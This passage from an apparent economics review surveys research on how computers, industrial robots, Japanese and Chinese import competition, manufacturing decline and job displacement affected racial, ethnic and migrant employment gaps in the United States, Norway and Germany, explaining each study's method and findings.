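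Gray and colleagues find that routine-manual work declined for both races after 1980. This seems to contradict Dicandia, but the two studies measure routine work differently. Jobs score lower on Dicandia's index if they need abstract skill or coordination, so clerks and cashiers score relatively high. Gray and colleagues' scale has no such deduction, so a toolmaker who also needs mathematics still ranks near the top. A Black man who left a machine shop to work behind a bank counter would count as leaving routine work on their scale but entering it on Dicandia's. It is therefore safer to say that Black men's share of clerical and similar routine jobs rose than that they moved into routine work in general.

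### Where routine workers went next

Snapshots cannot show what became of a particular worker, so Gray and colleagues also followed individual men. For 1900 to 1940, they used census records that other researchers had matched by name, birthplace and year of birth. For the decades after 1968, they used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has interviewed the same families repeatedly over many years. In both periods, they compared each man's jobs ten years apart.

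Black and white men whose jobs ranked at the 75th percentile for routine-manual content were both predicted to be in less routine jobs a decade later. White men were far more likely to move into analytic work, and Black men were more likely to move into physical work. Most of these differences have shrunk since the early twentieth century, but Black men leaving routine work are now more likely to end up in physical jobs than before the Second World War.

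Black men who reached analytic jobs also found it harder than white men to keep them. Before the war, if a Black man and a white man started at the same analytic rank, the Black man's job ranked about 20 points below the white man's ten years later. In the modern survey, the difference is about 10 points. On the pre-war scale, that was like a Black watchman becoming a farm labourer while a white watchman stayed a watchman.

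For the years before 1940, the census is large enough to compare Black and white men who started in the same occupation, industry and county, and so would have faced much the same machines. Among these men, the Black men's later jobs ranked 6.0 points higher on the physical scale than the white men's, compared with 6.2 points without these restrictions. This is strong evidence that the two groups adjusted differently to similar conditions. The modern survey is too small for the same test, so the best evidence that location doesn't explain the difference comes from before the computer.

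Gray and colleagues doubt that unemployment is the reason. They argue that if it were, Black men would have fallen furthest behind in physical work, which was shrinking fastest, but the gap was also large in analytic work, which was growing. This argument isn't conclusive, because a man who loses an analytic job and can't afford a long search may take a physical one, which would produce the gap they found. The modern comparison also includes only men who reported an occupation at both dates. Black men were 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to report none ten years later, so the comparison leaves out some of the worst outcomes.

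Gray and colleagues calculate that today's racial wage gap would be about 20% smaller if Black men had the same mix of tasks as white men. Before 1970, it would have been as much as 50% smaller. The calculation covers men aged 30 to 45 and holds the pay for each task fixed, although moving many workers into analytic jobs could lower what those jobs pay. The same tasks now pay best for both Black and white men, but Black men can still earn less for doing them. In the most recent figures, differences in pay for the same tasks matter more to the gap than differences in the tasks themselves.

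These findings complicate a leading account of American wage inequality. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided workers into groups by sex, age, schooling, race and whether they were born abroad. They estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over, which they call task displacement. Falling relative wages among groups that had specialised in routine tasks in fast-automating industries accounted for 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. Task displacement is based on the jobs each group held at the start. If Black and white workers leave the same job for different destinations, as Gray and colleagues found, one group can lose more than the other even when both face the same displacement.

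### Robots as a sharper test

Researchers can trace the effects of industrial robots more convincingly than those of office computers because they know which industries installed robots and when. *The Effects of Industrial Robots on U.S. Local Labor Markets* (Lerch, 2023) covers 722 commuting zones between 1993 and 2014, when American industry added about 180,000 robots, or 1.6 per thousand workers. Lerch estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had adopted nationally.

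A booming industry might buy robots and hire people at the same time, which would hide any harm from the robots. Lerch therefore used only the part of American robot adoption that could be predicted from robot use in the same industries in seven European countries. A better welding robot should appeal to carmakers in both Sweden and Michigan, but a purely American boom should have little effect on Swedish factories.

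*From Blue- to Steel-Collar Jobs* (Lerch, 2025) finds that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the white employment rate by 1.2 percentage points and the non-white rate by 2.9. The estimates imply losses of about 4.1 points for Hispanic workers, 3.5 for Black workers and 1.9 for other minorities, though the difference between Hispanic and Black workers is too small to be statistically reliable. Losses were similar for minorities born in the United States and those born abroad. People without a college degree accounted for the widening gap between white and non-white employment. Over the whole study period, robots lowered employment by 1.8 points among white people and 4.5 points among non-white people.

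These effects are relative to what would otherwise have happened. The actual employment gap between white and non-white Americans narrowed from 7.9 points in 1990 to about 5.5 in 2014. It narrowed by 3.2 points in the quarter of zones with the fewest new robots and by 1.8 points in the quarter with the most. The estimates come from comparing places, so applying them to the whole country assumes that robots did not create jobs elsewhere.

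Minorities' greater losses do not seem to have come mainly from more of them working alongside robots, although the American Economic Association stresses this kind of concentration in its summary of the research. Lerch finds that the gap widened mostly in blue-collar jobs, but about four-fifths of the widening came from outside manufacturing, mainly from services, where there were hardly any robots. In the industries that installed most of the robots, the losses of white and non-white workers did not differ significantly.

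When factory workers lose their wages, they spend less at local shops and restaurants, which then cut jobs. White workers leaving the factories may also have been quicker to get the remaining service jobs, because of their skills or because employers preferred them. Lerch's data cover places rather than individual workers' careers, so they can't separate these explanations.

However, each additional robot per thousand workers narrowed the racial wage gap by about 1.3%, although the estimate is only weakly significant. White workers' average pay fell, while other workers' did not. Lerch suggests this is most likely because white workers who lost mid-level jobs took worse-paid ones, which lowered their group's average, while more Black and Hispanic workers stopped working and were no longer counted in theirs.

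The Century Foundation, an American think tank, also found the largest harm among young, less-educated Black men and women. The result for women matters because Dicandia's study and the career records in Gray and colleagues' work cover only men.

Lerch also estimated the effect of computers. In places that adopted more personal computers, the racial employment gap widened by about as much as it did with robots, because employment fell among minorities and did not change significantly among white people. But Lerch had no European comparison to isolate the effect of computers, and included them mainly to avoid mistaking their effects for those of robots. Places that bought many computers may have differed in other ways. A separate measure, based on how routine a place's jobs had been, showed no clear effect on the racial employment gap.

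## Import competition and factory closures compared across places

Imports from Japan in the 1970s and 1980s widened the gap between Black and white American men, while imports from China after 2000 narrowed the employment gap between Black and white workers. Both results come from comparing places, as Lerch did with robots. The same kind of comparison suggests that Hispanic workers lost ground relative to white workers for some years after imports from China surged.

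### Turning national imports into a local shock

Trade statistics record how much furniture the United States buys from abroad, but not which town's factory lost the orders. Economists therefore divide the national growth in imports among commuting zones according to the industries that each zone had in a base year. For China, the usual measure is:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × growth in imports as a percentage of US spending on the industry's goods)

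Suppose furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 20% of what Americans spend on furniture, and no other imports change. A zone with 10% of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of 0.10 × 20 = 2, and a zone with 1% has an exposure of 0.2. The main study of Japan measures exposure in dollars per worker instead. If furniture imports grow by $1 billion and a zone has 5% of the country's furniture workers, its share of the growth is $50 million. If the zone has 50,000 workers in total, its exposure is $1,000 per worker.

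The base year has to come before most of the damage. If researchers used later job counts, a town whose furniture factories had all closed would appear to have no exposure to furniture imports.

This measure is still flawed because imports can rise for domestic reasons. If American toymakers do badly, shops will buy more foreign toys, and the industry's decline will have caused the rise in imports. Researchers deal with this as Lerch did for robots, by using only the part of the growth that other countries' figures predict. Economists call such a predictor an instrument. For China, the instrument combines the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Spain, with each American zone's mix of industries about ten years earlier. It works less well if tastes change in all the rich countries at once.

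Even with a perfect instrument, researchers can only compare more exposed zones with less exposed ones. Suppose that imports lower employment by 3 points in exposed zones and by 1 point everywhere else. The comparison shows a loss of 2 points. It would show the same loss if imports lowered employment by 1 point in exposed zones and raised it by 1 point elsewhere, although the country as a whole might then have gained jobs. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) stress in *Places versus people* that their estimates are relative in this sense and leave out any effect that one zone has on another. Adding up local estimates therefore can't show how many jobs a country, or an ethnic group, lost to imports.

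### Imports and offshoring

A shirt made in an American firm's overseas workshop can look the same in trade statistics as one made by a foreign rival. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers displaced by trade, covered job losses from both offshoring and import competition.

Offshoring can affect workers differently from import competition. A firm that offshores its sewing survives, and may hire designers or sales staff at home. *Racial and Ethnic Inequality and the China Shock* (Kahn, Oldenski and Park, 2022) cites several studies that found offshoring had much smaller effects on American workers than import competition, or even positive effects. It also cites research showing that the large multinationals responsible for most of the factory jobs lost to Chinese competition were adding service jobs at the same time.

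Some firms also benefit from imports because they buy them. Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo (2026), in *To Find Relative Earnings Gains After the China Shock, Look Upstream*, found relative earnings gains among Americans who worked outside manufacturing. These workers gained more from Chinese competition among their employers' suppliers than they lost from competition elsewhere. The gains were smaller for low earners and recent hires, and manufacturing workers had none. A group with many recent hires would therefore tend to benefit less.

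### Japan: Black men lost factory jobs and white men gained them

Black men's median earnings rose from 52% of white men's in 1962 to 70% in 1976, then fell to 61% by 1984. Japanese goods' share of American spending on manufactures rose from 1.1% in 1975 to 3.5% in 1986. In *Stalled Racial Progress and Japanese Trade in the 1970s and 1980s*, Batistich and Bond (2019) tested whether the two were connected. They compared changes among working-age men across 358 commuting zones between 1970 and 1990, using Japan's exports to six other highly developed countries as their instrument.

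Each additional $1,000 of Japanese imports per worker lowered the share of Black men with manufacturing jobs by 0.59 percentage points. The imports had no effect on total manufacturing employment because gains among white men offset the losses among Black men, so a study of the total alone would have found no harm.

That aggregate result depends on what the comparison holds constant. Manufacturing shrank more in the exposed zones, but Batistich and Bond could explain all the difference by the education of the local workforce and the size and occupational mix of local manufacturing.

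Black men were no more exposed to Japanese import competition than white men. The average Black worker lived in a zone where Japanese imports grew by $1,413 per worker, compared with $1,601 for the average white worker. In the three-part formula, the damage came from a higher chance of displacement and a higher cost of each lost job.

Batistich and Bond think this happened because factories responded to Japanese competition by hiring more skilled workers. The job losses were concentrated among Black men who had not finished high school, and the gains among white men who had been to college. Factories in exposed zones employed more engineers and other professionals, and more educated people on the production line. In 1970, about 60% of Black manufacturing workers had no high-school diploma and 84% did production work, compared with 38% and 66% of white manufacturing workers.

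Schooling figures understate Black workers' disadvantage, because more than half of those in the North, where most of the factories were, had grown up in the South and attended its segregated schools. Southern-born Black men suffered the largest losses. Batistich and Bond found little evidence that prejudice explained the unequal effect of imports, but their measure of prejudice would not capture how segregation had affected these men as children.

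They also found little evidence that unions explained the difference. Japanese imports sped up white residents' departure from central cities but did not push factory jobs into the suburbs. The losses therefore seem separate from those Miller traced to employers leaving the city.

Nearly all the Black men who lost factory jobs to Japanese competition left the labour force. For each $1,000 of imports per worker, the racial gap in the share of men neither working nor looking for work widened by 0.54 percentage points, almost as much as Black manufacturing employment fell. The gap in men's median earnings, including men who earned nothing, widened by 3.6 log points, and the gap in the share of people on welfare widened by 0.6 percentage points.

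Layoffs like these undid the Black blue-collar middle class that Lazonick and colleagues described. Batistich and Bond calculate that, if their local estimates hold nationally, Japanese imports can explain 34% to 44% of the relative fall in Black men's median earnings between 1970 and 1990, and 17% to 23% of the relative rise in the share of Black men outside the labour force.

### Exposure to Chinese imports

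China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Autor and colleagues calculate that its share of American spending on manufactured goods rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007. Textiles and furniture were among the industries under the most pressure, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025).

Kahn and colleagues compared exposure between groups, taking into account both where people lived and which industries employed them. In the 2024 version of their study, average exposure was 15% lower for Black people than for white people and 21% higher for Hispanic people. The appendix to the version published in 2026 gives revised averages of 1.09 for white, 0.87 for Black and 1.27 for Hispanic people, which makes exposure about 20% lower for Black people than for white people and 17% higher for Hispanic people.

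Black people were less exposed mainly because of where they lived. Atlanta, Washington, Baltimore and New Orleans have large Black populations and made little that China was starting to export. Chicago and Raleigh were among the exceptions. The industries Black people worked in reduced their exposure a little further.

Hispanic people also lived in slightly less exposed zones on average, although that average combines hard-hit Los Angeles with places such as Las Vegas that faced little import competition. The industries they worked in more than offset this advantage. In 2000, 9.6% of Hispanic adults worked in manufacturing, compared with 11.0% of white adults, but Hispanic factory workers were more likely to make textiles, toys and other goods in which China competed.

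### A narrower gap, partly through white losses

Kahn and colleagues compared employment rates in 2000 with those in later years across 722 commuting zones. They report the effects of one unit of exposure, which is close to what the average white person faced.

| Effect of one unit of exposure on employment rates | 2000 to 2008–13 | 2000 to 2014–19 |
|---|---|---|
| White adults, manufacturing | −6.9% | −9.5% |
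| White adults, all work | −0.9% | −1.3% |
| Black adults relative to white, all work | +2.8% | +1.9% |
| Hispanic adults relative to white, all work | −1.1% | −0.8% |

All three groups lost manufacturing jobs at rates too similar to tell apart. The groups differed outside manufacturing, where white employment hardly changed and Black employment rose by 2.9% relative to white employment in both periods. In the 2024 version, these relative gains were mostly in professional services and in a group of industries that covers shops, wholesalers, transport and warehouses. They appeared among men and women, at every level of schooling and in every age group, so the make-up of the Black workforce does not seem to explain them. Black workers' hourly pay did not fall relative to white workers' pay, which suggests that Black workers did not get these jobs by accepting lower wages.

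Kahn and colleagues then combined these effects with each group's actual exposure, and estimated that the China shock narrowed the Black-white employment gap by 2.9 log points, or about 2 percentage points. That is 15% of the 13-point gap in 2000, when 74% of white adults and 61% of Black adults had jobs.

Lower exposure accounts for none of this, because its two effects cancelled out. Living away from the hardest-hit zones protected some Black workers' factory jobs, but it also kept them away from the zones where Black employment in other industries was growing fastest.

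Falling white employment accounts for a substantial part of the relative gain in Black employment. In the table, Black employment gains 2.8% on white employment by 2008–13, and the fall in white employment makes up 0.9 of that. By 2014–19, the white fall makes up 1.3 of the 1.9% gain, or about two-thirds. The rest is a small rise in Black employment compared with less exposed zones, which Kahn and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Black workers in hard-hit zones did better than their white neighbours, but there is no firm evidence that they did better than Black workers in less exposed zones.

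The finding that the gap between Black and white employment narrowed has held up fairly well. Before 2000, the gap had not been changing differently in the more exposed zones. When Kahn and colleagues compared Black and white workers only within the same zone and year, the effect was about half as large but still clear. Because all furniture towns share a single shock, the 722 zones provide fewer independent tests than they appear to. In a check that accounts for this, the relative Black gain stayed about the same size but became only weakly significant, while the white loss halved and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that the gap narrowed is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much of the narrowing came from white losses.

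### A setback for Hispanic workers

Hispanic workers' losses were largest around 2008 to 2010 and were mostly outside manufacturing. Kahn and colleagues attribute these losses to differences in schooling and in construction employment. Hispanic workers were much more likely than white workers to have left high school without a diploma, and people without one did badly in exposed zones whatever their ethnicity. Many Hispanic men also worked in construction, and other researchers had found that the housing crash was worse in the zones that faced the most Chinese competition. When Kahn and colleagues accounted for these differences, the Hispanic disadvantage disappeared.

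Hispanic employment outside manufacturing rose when imports hit industries in which Hispanic people worked, but fell when imports hit industries that employed mostly white workers. One explanation is that Hispanic cleaners, drivers and kitchen staff depended on spending by white factory workers. However, the two kinds of shock tend to hit the same zones, so their effects are hard to separate.

Kahn and colleagues describe the setback as short-lived, but in the published figures the overall Hispanic disadvantage shrank only from 1.1% to 0.8% and is not clearly different from zero in either period. The evidence is therefore weak both that the setback occurred and that it ended. Migration could also have made it look shorter than it was. In *Trading Places*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2024) found that the foreign-born population of exposed zones fell proportionally more than the native-born population.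 If Hispanic immigrants who lost their jobs moved away, the employment rate of those who stayed would recover even if those who left never found work.

### Why the second surge had a different effect

Kahn and colleagues' explanation is that by 2000 Black workers had fewer manufacturing jobs left to lose. In 1980, after two decades of progress helped by anti-discrimination law, they were slightly more likely than white workers to have a manufacturing job. Over the next 20 years they left the sector faster than white workers, as automation and Japanese competition cut jobs.

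Factory work had also become less advantageous for the Black workers who remained in it. In the early 1980s, Black manufacturing workers were more likely than white ones to belong to a union, but this lead shrank over the following decades. The extra pay Black workers earned in manufacturing, once similar to white workers' premium, was well below it by 2000. Of the Black manufacturing workers who changed employers that year, about 76% went to a job outside manufacturing, compared with 68% of white and Hispanic workers. The difference in pay between a factory job and a shop or warehouse job was smaller for Black workers, and more of their former colleagues had already made the move.

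On this account, the earlier losses prepared Black workers for the later shock. Kahn and colleagues also mention the possibility that Black workers took the new jobs because they had fewer other means of support. A white worker with savings or a spouse's income could afford to turn down a warehouse job. Selection may also have played a part. The Black men whom Japanese competition had pushed out of the labour force were no longer in factories when Chinese competition arrived, so those still there in 2000 may have been the ones best able to find other work.

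Lerch's results on robots suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Robots were spreading during the surge in Chinese imports, yet they lowered Black employment more than white employment, mainly outside manufacturing. If Black workers had escaped harm from imports because few of them still relied on factories, they should have escaped harm from robots too. Imports, however, create work unloading, storing and selling goods, and some of the growth in Black employment was in this work. A robot in a car plant creates few jobs of that kind. If this is the reason, the effect on a group depends on whether the shock also creates jobs its members can get, and their earlier retreat from the threatened industry won't be enough to protect them.

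### Half a century of factory decline

In *Torn Apart?*, Gould (2018) studied a longer period, 1960 to 2010, and found a wider racial gap. He used census data to compare cities by the share of men who worked in manufacturing. That share fell from 28% to 14% among white men and from 21% to 10% among Black men. In 1970, manufacturing was the third-best-paid of 13 sectors for Black men.

Gould estimates that the decline of manufacturing lowered the employment rate of Black men by 5.6 percentage points and their wages by 13.3%. White men's employment and wages fell by less, so the racial gap among men widened by 3.4 points in employment and 12% in wages. The decline also raised poverty among Black children by 9 points and widened the gap between Black and white children's poverty rates by 5.4 points. Death rates before the age of 65 rose among men of both races, but more among Black men.

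Gould's result differs from the result for China mainly because Gould measured the fall in a city's manufacturing share from any cause, including robots, Japanese or Chinese imports, and factories moving to another state. Kahn and colleagues isolated one cause, Chinese imports after 2000, which also brought in goods for other people to sell. Gould's period also includes the years in which Black men had the most to lose. But timing may not fully explain the difference, because Gould reports that most of the results hold in different periods.

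The two studies also cover different people. Gould's figures for men include only those aged 25 to 55 who were born in the United States, while Kahn and colleagues included men and women aged 16 to 64. Manufacturing employed far more men than women, so the effects should be larger in a study of men alone.

The studies are compatible if the long decline in factory jobs generally hurt Black workers more and Chinese imports were an exception. In that case, the loss of factory jobs since 1960 has widened the racial gap overall, and Chinese imports reversed a small part of that widening.

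### Rates, head counts and shares

A direct disagreement about China comes from William Spriggs, Nyanya Browne and Bethel Cole-Smith of Howard University. They also compared commuting zones, and found that Chinese import competition increased racial inequality, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *The Impact of Trade on Black Workers* (2023). They judged this by the change in the Black share of employment, whereas Kahn and colleagues used the percentage of Black adults who had jobs. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented zone:

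| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White adults with jobs | 525 of 700 (75%) | 504 of 700 (72%) |
| Black adults with jobs | 90 of 150 (60%) | 84 of 140 (60%) |
| Hispanic adults with jobs | 105 of 150 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Black-white gap in employment rates | 15 points | 12 points |
| Black share of all jobs | 12.5% | 11.5% |

Inequality between Black and white people has fallen, as measured by Kahn and colleagues. The Black share of jobs has also fallen because there are fewer Black residents and more Hispanic ones, but a Black adult is just as likely to have a job as before.

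Autor and colleagues divided the number of workers from each group in a zone by the zone's entire working-age population in 2000. By 2019, employment among Black and white people without college degrees was lower in zones exposed to import competition than it would otherwise have been. The Black shortfall was nearly as large as the white one, although Black people had held only 9% of manufacturing jobs in 2000 and white people 69%. These figures look much worse for Black workers than those of Kahn and colleagues.

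Migration can explain at least some of the difference. Autor and colleagues found that fewer workers moved to exposed zones from elsewhere in the country, and that this drop was mainly among white and Black people born in the United States. If a Black worker stays and works in Atlanta instead of moving to a furniture town in North Carolina, the town's count of Black workers is lower than it would have been, but nobody has become unemployed. The rate is therefore the better guide to the gap between two groups, as long as people who lose their jobs don't leave the zone in large numbers. The count better shows which groups shared in a town's recovery.

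In a zone one standard deviation more exposed to import competition than average, manufacturing lost jobs equal to 1.4% of the initial working-age population by 2019, or about one factory job in seven. Other industries added jobs equal to 3.5% of that population, mostly after 2010, in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants. Almost all the net growth went to US-born Hispanic workers and to college-educated immigrants, most of them Asian. In 2000, many of the new workers were children or had not yet held a job in the United States.

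The new jobs were also worse than the old ones. About 62% of the net gain was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of American earnings, and only 6% was in the top third. The population grew faster than the number of jobs, so the share of adults with work was still about 1 percentage point lower than in less exposed zones. But by 2019 that difference was no longer statistically significant.

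## What happens to displaced workers, followed one by one

Researchers follow individual workers, using surveys or government records of pay and benefits, to learn whether those who lost their jobs found new ones, moved away or stopped looking. Comparisons of places can't show this. Following individuals also lets researchers measure the risk of losing a job separately from the harm that follows, whereas a town's employment rate combines the two.

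Most of the layoffs in these studies happened in recessions or bankruptcies, so the evidence is about how different groups fare when jobs disappear for any reason, not only because of technology or trade.

### Measuring what a layoff costs

The usual method compares displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs:

cost = change in stayers' pay − change in displaced workers' pay

Suppose a machinist earned $40,000 before a plant closed and earns $34,000 three years later. Similar machinists elsewhere went from $40,000 to $44,000. The closure cost the machinist $10,000 a year, not $6,000, because it also took away the raises.

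Five years after losing a job, young American men still earned 9% less than they could have expected to earn without the job loss, according to Kletzer and Fairlie's *The Long-Term Costs of Job Displacement for Young Adult Workers* (2003). Across workers generally, the economists Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury found an earnings loss of about 16% after five years, according to Equitable Growth's *New research reveals discriminatory disparities by race in U.S. job displacement*. Slightly under half of that loss came from working fewer hours, and the rest from lower hourly pay.

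The method fails if employers dismiss the people who would have done badly anyway. Researchers therefore prefer to study plant closures and mass layoffs, and they check that both groups' pay was moving in parallel before the job losses. Many also include only workers who had spent several years with the same employer, which leaves out recent hires and people in casual work.

### Black workers' higher risk of displacement

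Fairlie and Kletzer (1998, *Jobs Lost, Jobs Regained*) used the official survey of displaced workers to compare Black and white American men between 1982 and 1991. Black men were 30% more likely to lose a job through displacement, and their re-employment rate was 30% lower. Differences in schooling and occupation explained part of both gaps. Kletzer (1991, *Job displacement*) had also blamed the industries where Black workers were concentrated, but the later study found that the mix of industries Black men worked in narrowed the gaps.

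*Unequally Insecure* (Wrigley-Field and Seltzer, 2020) extended the record to 2017. The table gives its figures for how much more likely Black workers were than white workers of the same sex to report a displacement in the previous three years.

| Surveys in the | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 19% | 27% |
| 1990s | 18% | 17% |
| 2000s | 24% | 26% |
| 2010s | 27% | 34% |

Among women, the racial gap in displacement stayed fairly constant in percentage points even as the ratio rose. Among men, Black graduates had a lower risk of displacement than white men without degrees in the 1980s. By the 2018 survey they had a higher risk, with 6.2% reporting a displacement, against 5.1% of white men without degrees.

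Wrigley-Field and Seltzer then asked whether the gap arose simply because Black workers held riskier jobs. They sorted workers by broad occupation, industry and sector, and by how routine or easy to offshore their occupations were. Most of the gap was between Black and white people in the same kind of job, particularly in recent years. A forecast that assigns every worker the average risk of their occupation would miss this part of the gap.

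However, the six occupational groups, such as "operatives and laborers," are very broad. The samples are also small, with 124 to 424 displaced Black men in each survey.

### Last hired, first fired?

Black unemployment rises by more percentage points than white unemployment in recessions and falls by more in recoveries. Unemployment can rise because more people lose jobs or because fewer find them, so the rate alone doesn't show whether employers hire Black workers last and dismiss them first, as many people inferred.

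Couch and Fairlie (2010), in *Last Hired, First Fired?*, measured movement into and out of unemployment separately. They used the monthly household survey, which interviews people for four months in a row, to track men aged 25 to 55 from one month to the next between 1989 and 2004. In an average month, 2.2% of employed Black men became unemployed, compared with 1.1% of white men. Among the unemployed, 29.4% of Black men and 33.6% of white men had found work a month later.

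If those rates stay constant, unemployment settles at:

unemployment rate = entry rate ÷ (entry rate + exit rate)

Couch and Fairlie's published rates of job loss and job finding imply an unemployment rate of 7.0% for Black men and 3.2% for white men. If Black men had lost jobs at white men's rate but still found them at their own rate, their unemployment rate would have been 3.6%. Couch and Fairlie attribute as much as 95% of the gap to job loss, while their published rates imply between about 80% and 90%, depending on the order of the calculation. By either estimate, Black men's unemployment was higher mainly because they lost jobs more often.

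The evidence supports the claim that Black men are "first fired" when the economy weakens. Among men of similar age, schooling, occupation and industry, the Black-white difference in the monthly risk of becoming unemployed was about 0.8 percentage points in a boom and 1.2 points in a deep recession. The evidence that Black men are "last hired" in a recovery is much weaker. Unemployed Black men were about 5 percentage points less likely than comparable white men to find work in a given month, and that difference did not shrink as the economy improved. Something like "last hired" applies to men who were not looking for work, because Black men in that group gained most, relative to white men, when the labour market was strong.

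The part of the unemployment gap that Couch and Fairlie couldn't explain with their data grew from 3.3 points near the peak of the business cycle to 4.4 around the trough. That would fit employers discriminating more when they have plenty of applicants. But seniority rules could also produce some or all of the increase, and Couch and Fairlie couldn't test this because they could not observe how long each man had been with his employer.

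*Unequal effects of the COVID-19 epidemic on employment* summarises research finding that foreign-born workers in the United States are often the first to lose their jobs in a downturn and also the first to find work in the recovery.

### Ten years of earnings after a recession

The best recent evidence on the cost of job loss by race comes from *Is the Scarring from Unemployment Worse for Black Workers?* (Quinby and Wettstein, 2025). It uses Social Security earnings records to follow men aged 28 to 45 who had spent five years with one employer before the recessions of 1990–91, 2000–01 or 2008–09. Black men made up 12% or 13% of each sample but 15%, 17% and 19% of those displaced in the three recessions, respectively.

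Ten years after losing their jobs, white men who had work still earned 28% to 40% less than they would have otherwise. After the 1990–91 recession, Black men's proportional loss was 21 percentage points larger than white men's at first and 23 points larger by 1999. After the two later recessions, Black men again lost more in the early years, but the difference disappeared within the decade. The sample included only about 200 to 300 displaced Black men for each recession, so Quinby and Wettstein can't rule out that the pattern was the same all three times.

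The study compares each displaced man with men of his own race who kept their jobs, so equal percentage losses don't mean that Black and white men ended up equally well off. Black men who kept their jobs fell a further 6% to 7% behind white men who did. A displaced Black man could therefore catch up with his Black former colleagues and still have lost ground to white men.

The definition of displacement may also hide some of the racial difference in the cost of job loss. The records don't give the reason a man left his job, so Quinby and Wettstein counted him as displaced if his pay fell more sharply than that of three-quarters of all leavers. This excludes anyone who lost a job and quickly found another with similar pay. If more white men than Black men did so, the true difference is larger than the estimate.

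### Norway: riskier employers and harder landings

European registers cover whole populations and link workers to their employers, but they usually identify immigrants by birthplace or citizenship, not by ethnicity or religion. *Job Loss and Immigrant Labor Market Performance* (Bratsberg, Raaum and Røed, 2016) followed private-sector workers in Norway from 1994 onwards and compared natives with immigrants from ten poorer countries, including Pakistan, Turkey, Somalia, Vietnam and Chile. Many of these immigrants come from Muslim countries, but the results can't isolate the effect of religion.

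| | Immigrant men | Native men | Immigrant women | Native women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer went bankrupt within three years | 2.9% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| In work after three years, if employer was stable | 89.4% | 97.4% | 84.3% | 94.7% |
| In work after three years, if employer went bankrupt | 78.2% | 89.7% | 66.9% | 84.4% |

Native men whose employer went bankrupt were as likely to have work three years later as immigrant men whose employer was stable. Among women, bankruptcy was associated with a fall in employment of 17 percentage points for immigrants and 10 for natives.

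Immigrant men were 4.1 percentage points more likely than native men to work for a firm that would soon go bankrupt or shed most of its staff. Industry explains little of this gap, which was still 3.5 points among men in the same industry. It fell to 1.3 points once Bratsberg and colleagues also accounted for schooling, experience, time with the employer, location and type of firm.

Failing firms may employ people who would have struggled anyway, so the raw comparison could exaggerate the effect of bankruptcy. Bratsberg and colleagues therefore narrowed the sample to people with steady work in firms that had not recently cut staff, which removed about two-thirds of the immigrant records and half of the native ones. *Job Loss and Immigrant Labour Market Performance* (Bratsberg, Raaum and Røed, 2018), the published version, reports that the damage to later employment and earnings is twice as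 large for immigrants from low-income countries as for natives. The 2016 version estimates that immigrants' more frequent job loss and its heavier consequences together account for about 60% of the difference in how many immigrants and natives left employment over three years.

Four years after their firms went bankrupt, immigrant men earned almost as much as immigrant men from stable firms. The gap narrowed because the men in stable firms had no earnings growth. Similarly, in the American data, displacement looks less costly for Black men because those who kept their jobs had slow pay growth.

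### Germany: the same layoff, different outcomes

Balgová and Illing (2024), in *The Labor Market Costs of Job Displacement by Migrant Status*, made a much closer comparison. They paired 15,638 migrants with natives of the same sex who lost jobs in the same occupation, workplace and year, and who had similar pay, age, schooling and length of service. Natives lost 52% of their earnings over the next five years, and migrants lost a further 9%.

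Migrants were on average 8 percentage points less likely than natives to have a job, and that gap did not close. Those who found work initially earned 13% less, though this difference halved within five years. An earlier paper, *Costs of Job Displacement for Migrants and Natives* (Illing and Koch, 2021), compared displaced workers with workers who had kept their jobs and also found that migrants lost more in both pay and employment.

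Because each pair came from the same workplace and occupation, neither the old employer nor the local economy at the time of the layoff can explain the gap. Migrants tended to move to lower-paying firms, which accounts for about 12% of the initial wage gap. Differences between areas with high and low unemployment were not statistically significant.

More migrants than natives also disappeared from the records, probably because some left Germany. When Balgová and Illing excluded everyone who disappeared, the wage gap hardly changed, but the employment gap after five years fell from 8 points to 4.

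Their sample covers full-time workers with at least three years' service at firms with 50 or more staff, so their findings are less informative about people in insecure jobs. They also define migrants by the first citizenship on record. A German citizen whose parents came from Turkey would therefore count as a native, even if employers treated them as a foreigner.

### Why some workers recover more slowly

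Discrimination, thin savings and skills tied to the lost job could each slow a worker's recovery, and earnings records alone can't distinguish them. Of these designs, matching workers from the same job, as Balgová and Illing did, controls for skills best. It removes most differences in occupation and experience, but not in language. A migrant may do well among colleagues who know the work and then fail an interview in German. Migrants from Africa, the Middle East and Asia, including Turkey, lost more than those from Europe, which could reflect language or prejudice.

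Quinby and Wettstein note that the loss of job-specific skills may matter less for Black Americans, because fewer Black workers hold jobs in which pay rises steeply with years of service. Employers who dismiss Black workers first may also let go of more capable people, who then recover faster. Discrimination in firing could therefore hide discrimination in hiring. Complete plant closures help separate the two, because the employer doesn't choose whom to keep.

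The most direct test of discrimination would be to repeat an experiment like that of Braun and colleagues, but give some of the fictitious applicants a recent layoff. Balgová and Illing tested for discrimination only indirectly. They expected employers to discriminate less where replacements were hard to find, and discrimination by customers or colleagues to matter more in jobs with close physical contact. Neither pattern clearly appeared, but Balgová and Illing don't rule discrimination out.

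The research found that former colleagues help migrants find work more than they help natives, but migrants have fewer such contacts, and those contacts work at lower-paying firms. These networks help individual migrants but don't close the gap between migrants and natives.

Having little savings should push people to accept a bad job quickly. Displaced Black men were slightly more likely than white men to be working again soon after the 1990–91 recession, despite their larger earnings losses. Quinby and Wettstein suggest that the Black men had less money to fund a long search, or expected discrimination and lowered their demands, but the earnings records don't include savings. Migrants in Germany were unemployed for longer than natives, and most people in the sample could claim 60% to 67% of their previous pay for at least a year. Savings are therefore a weaker explanation there.

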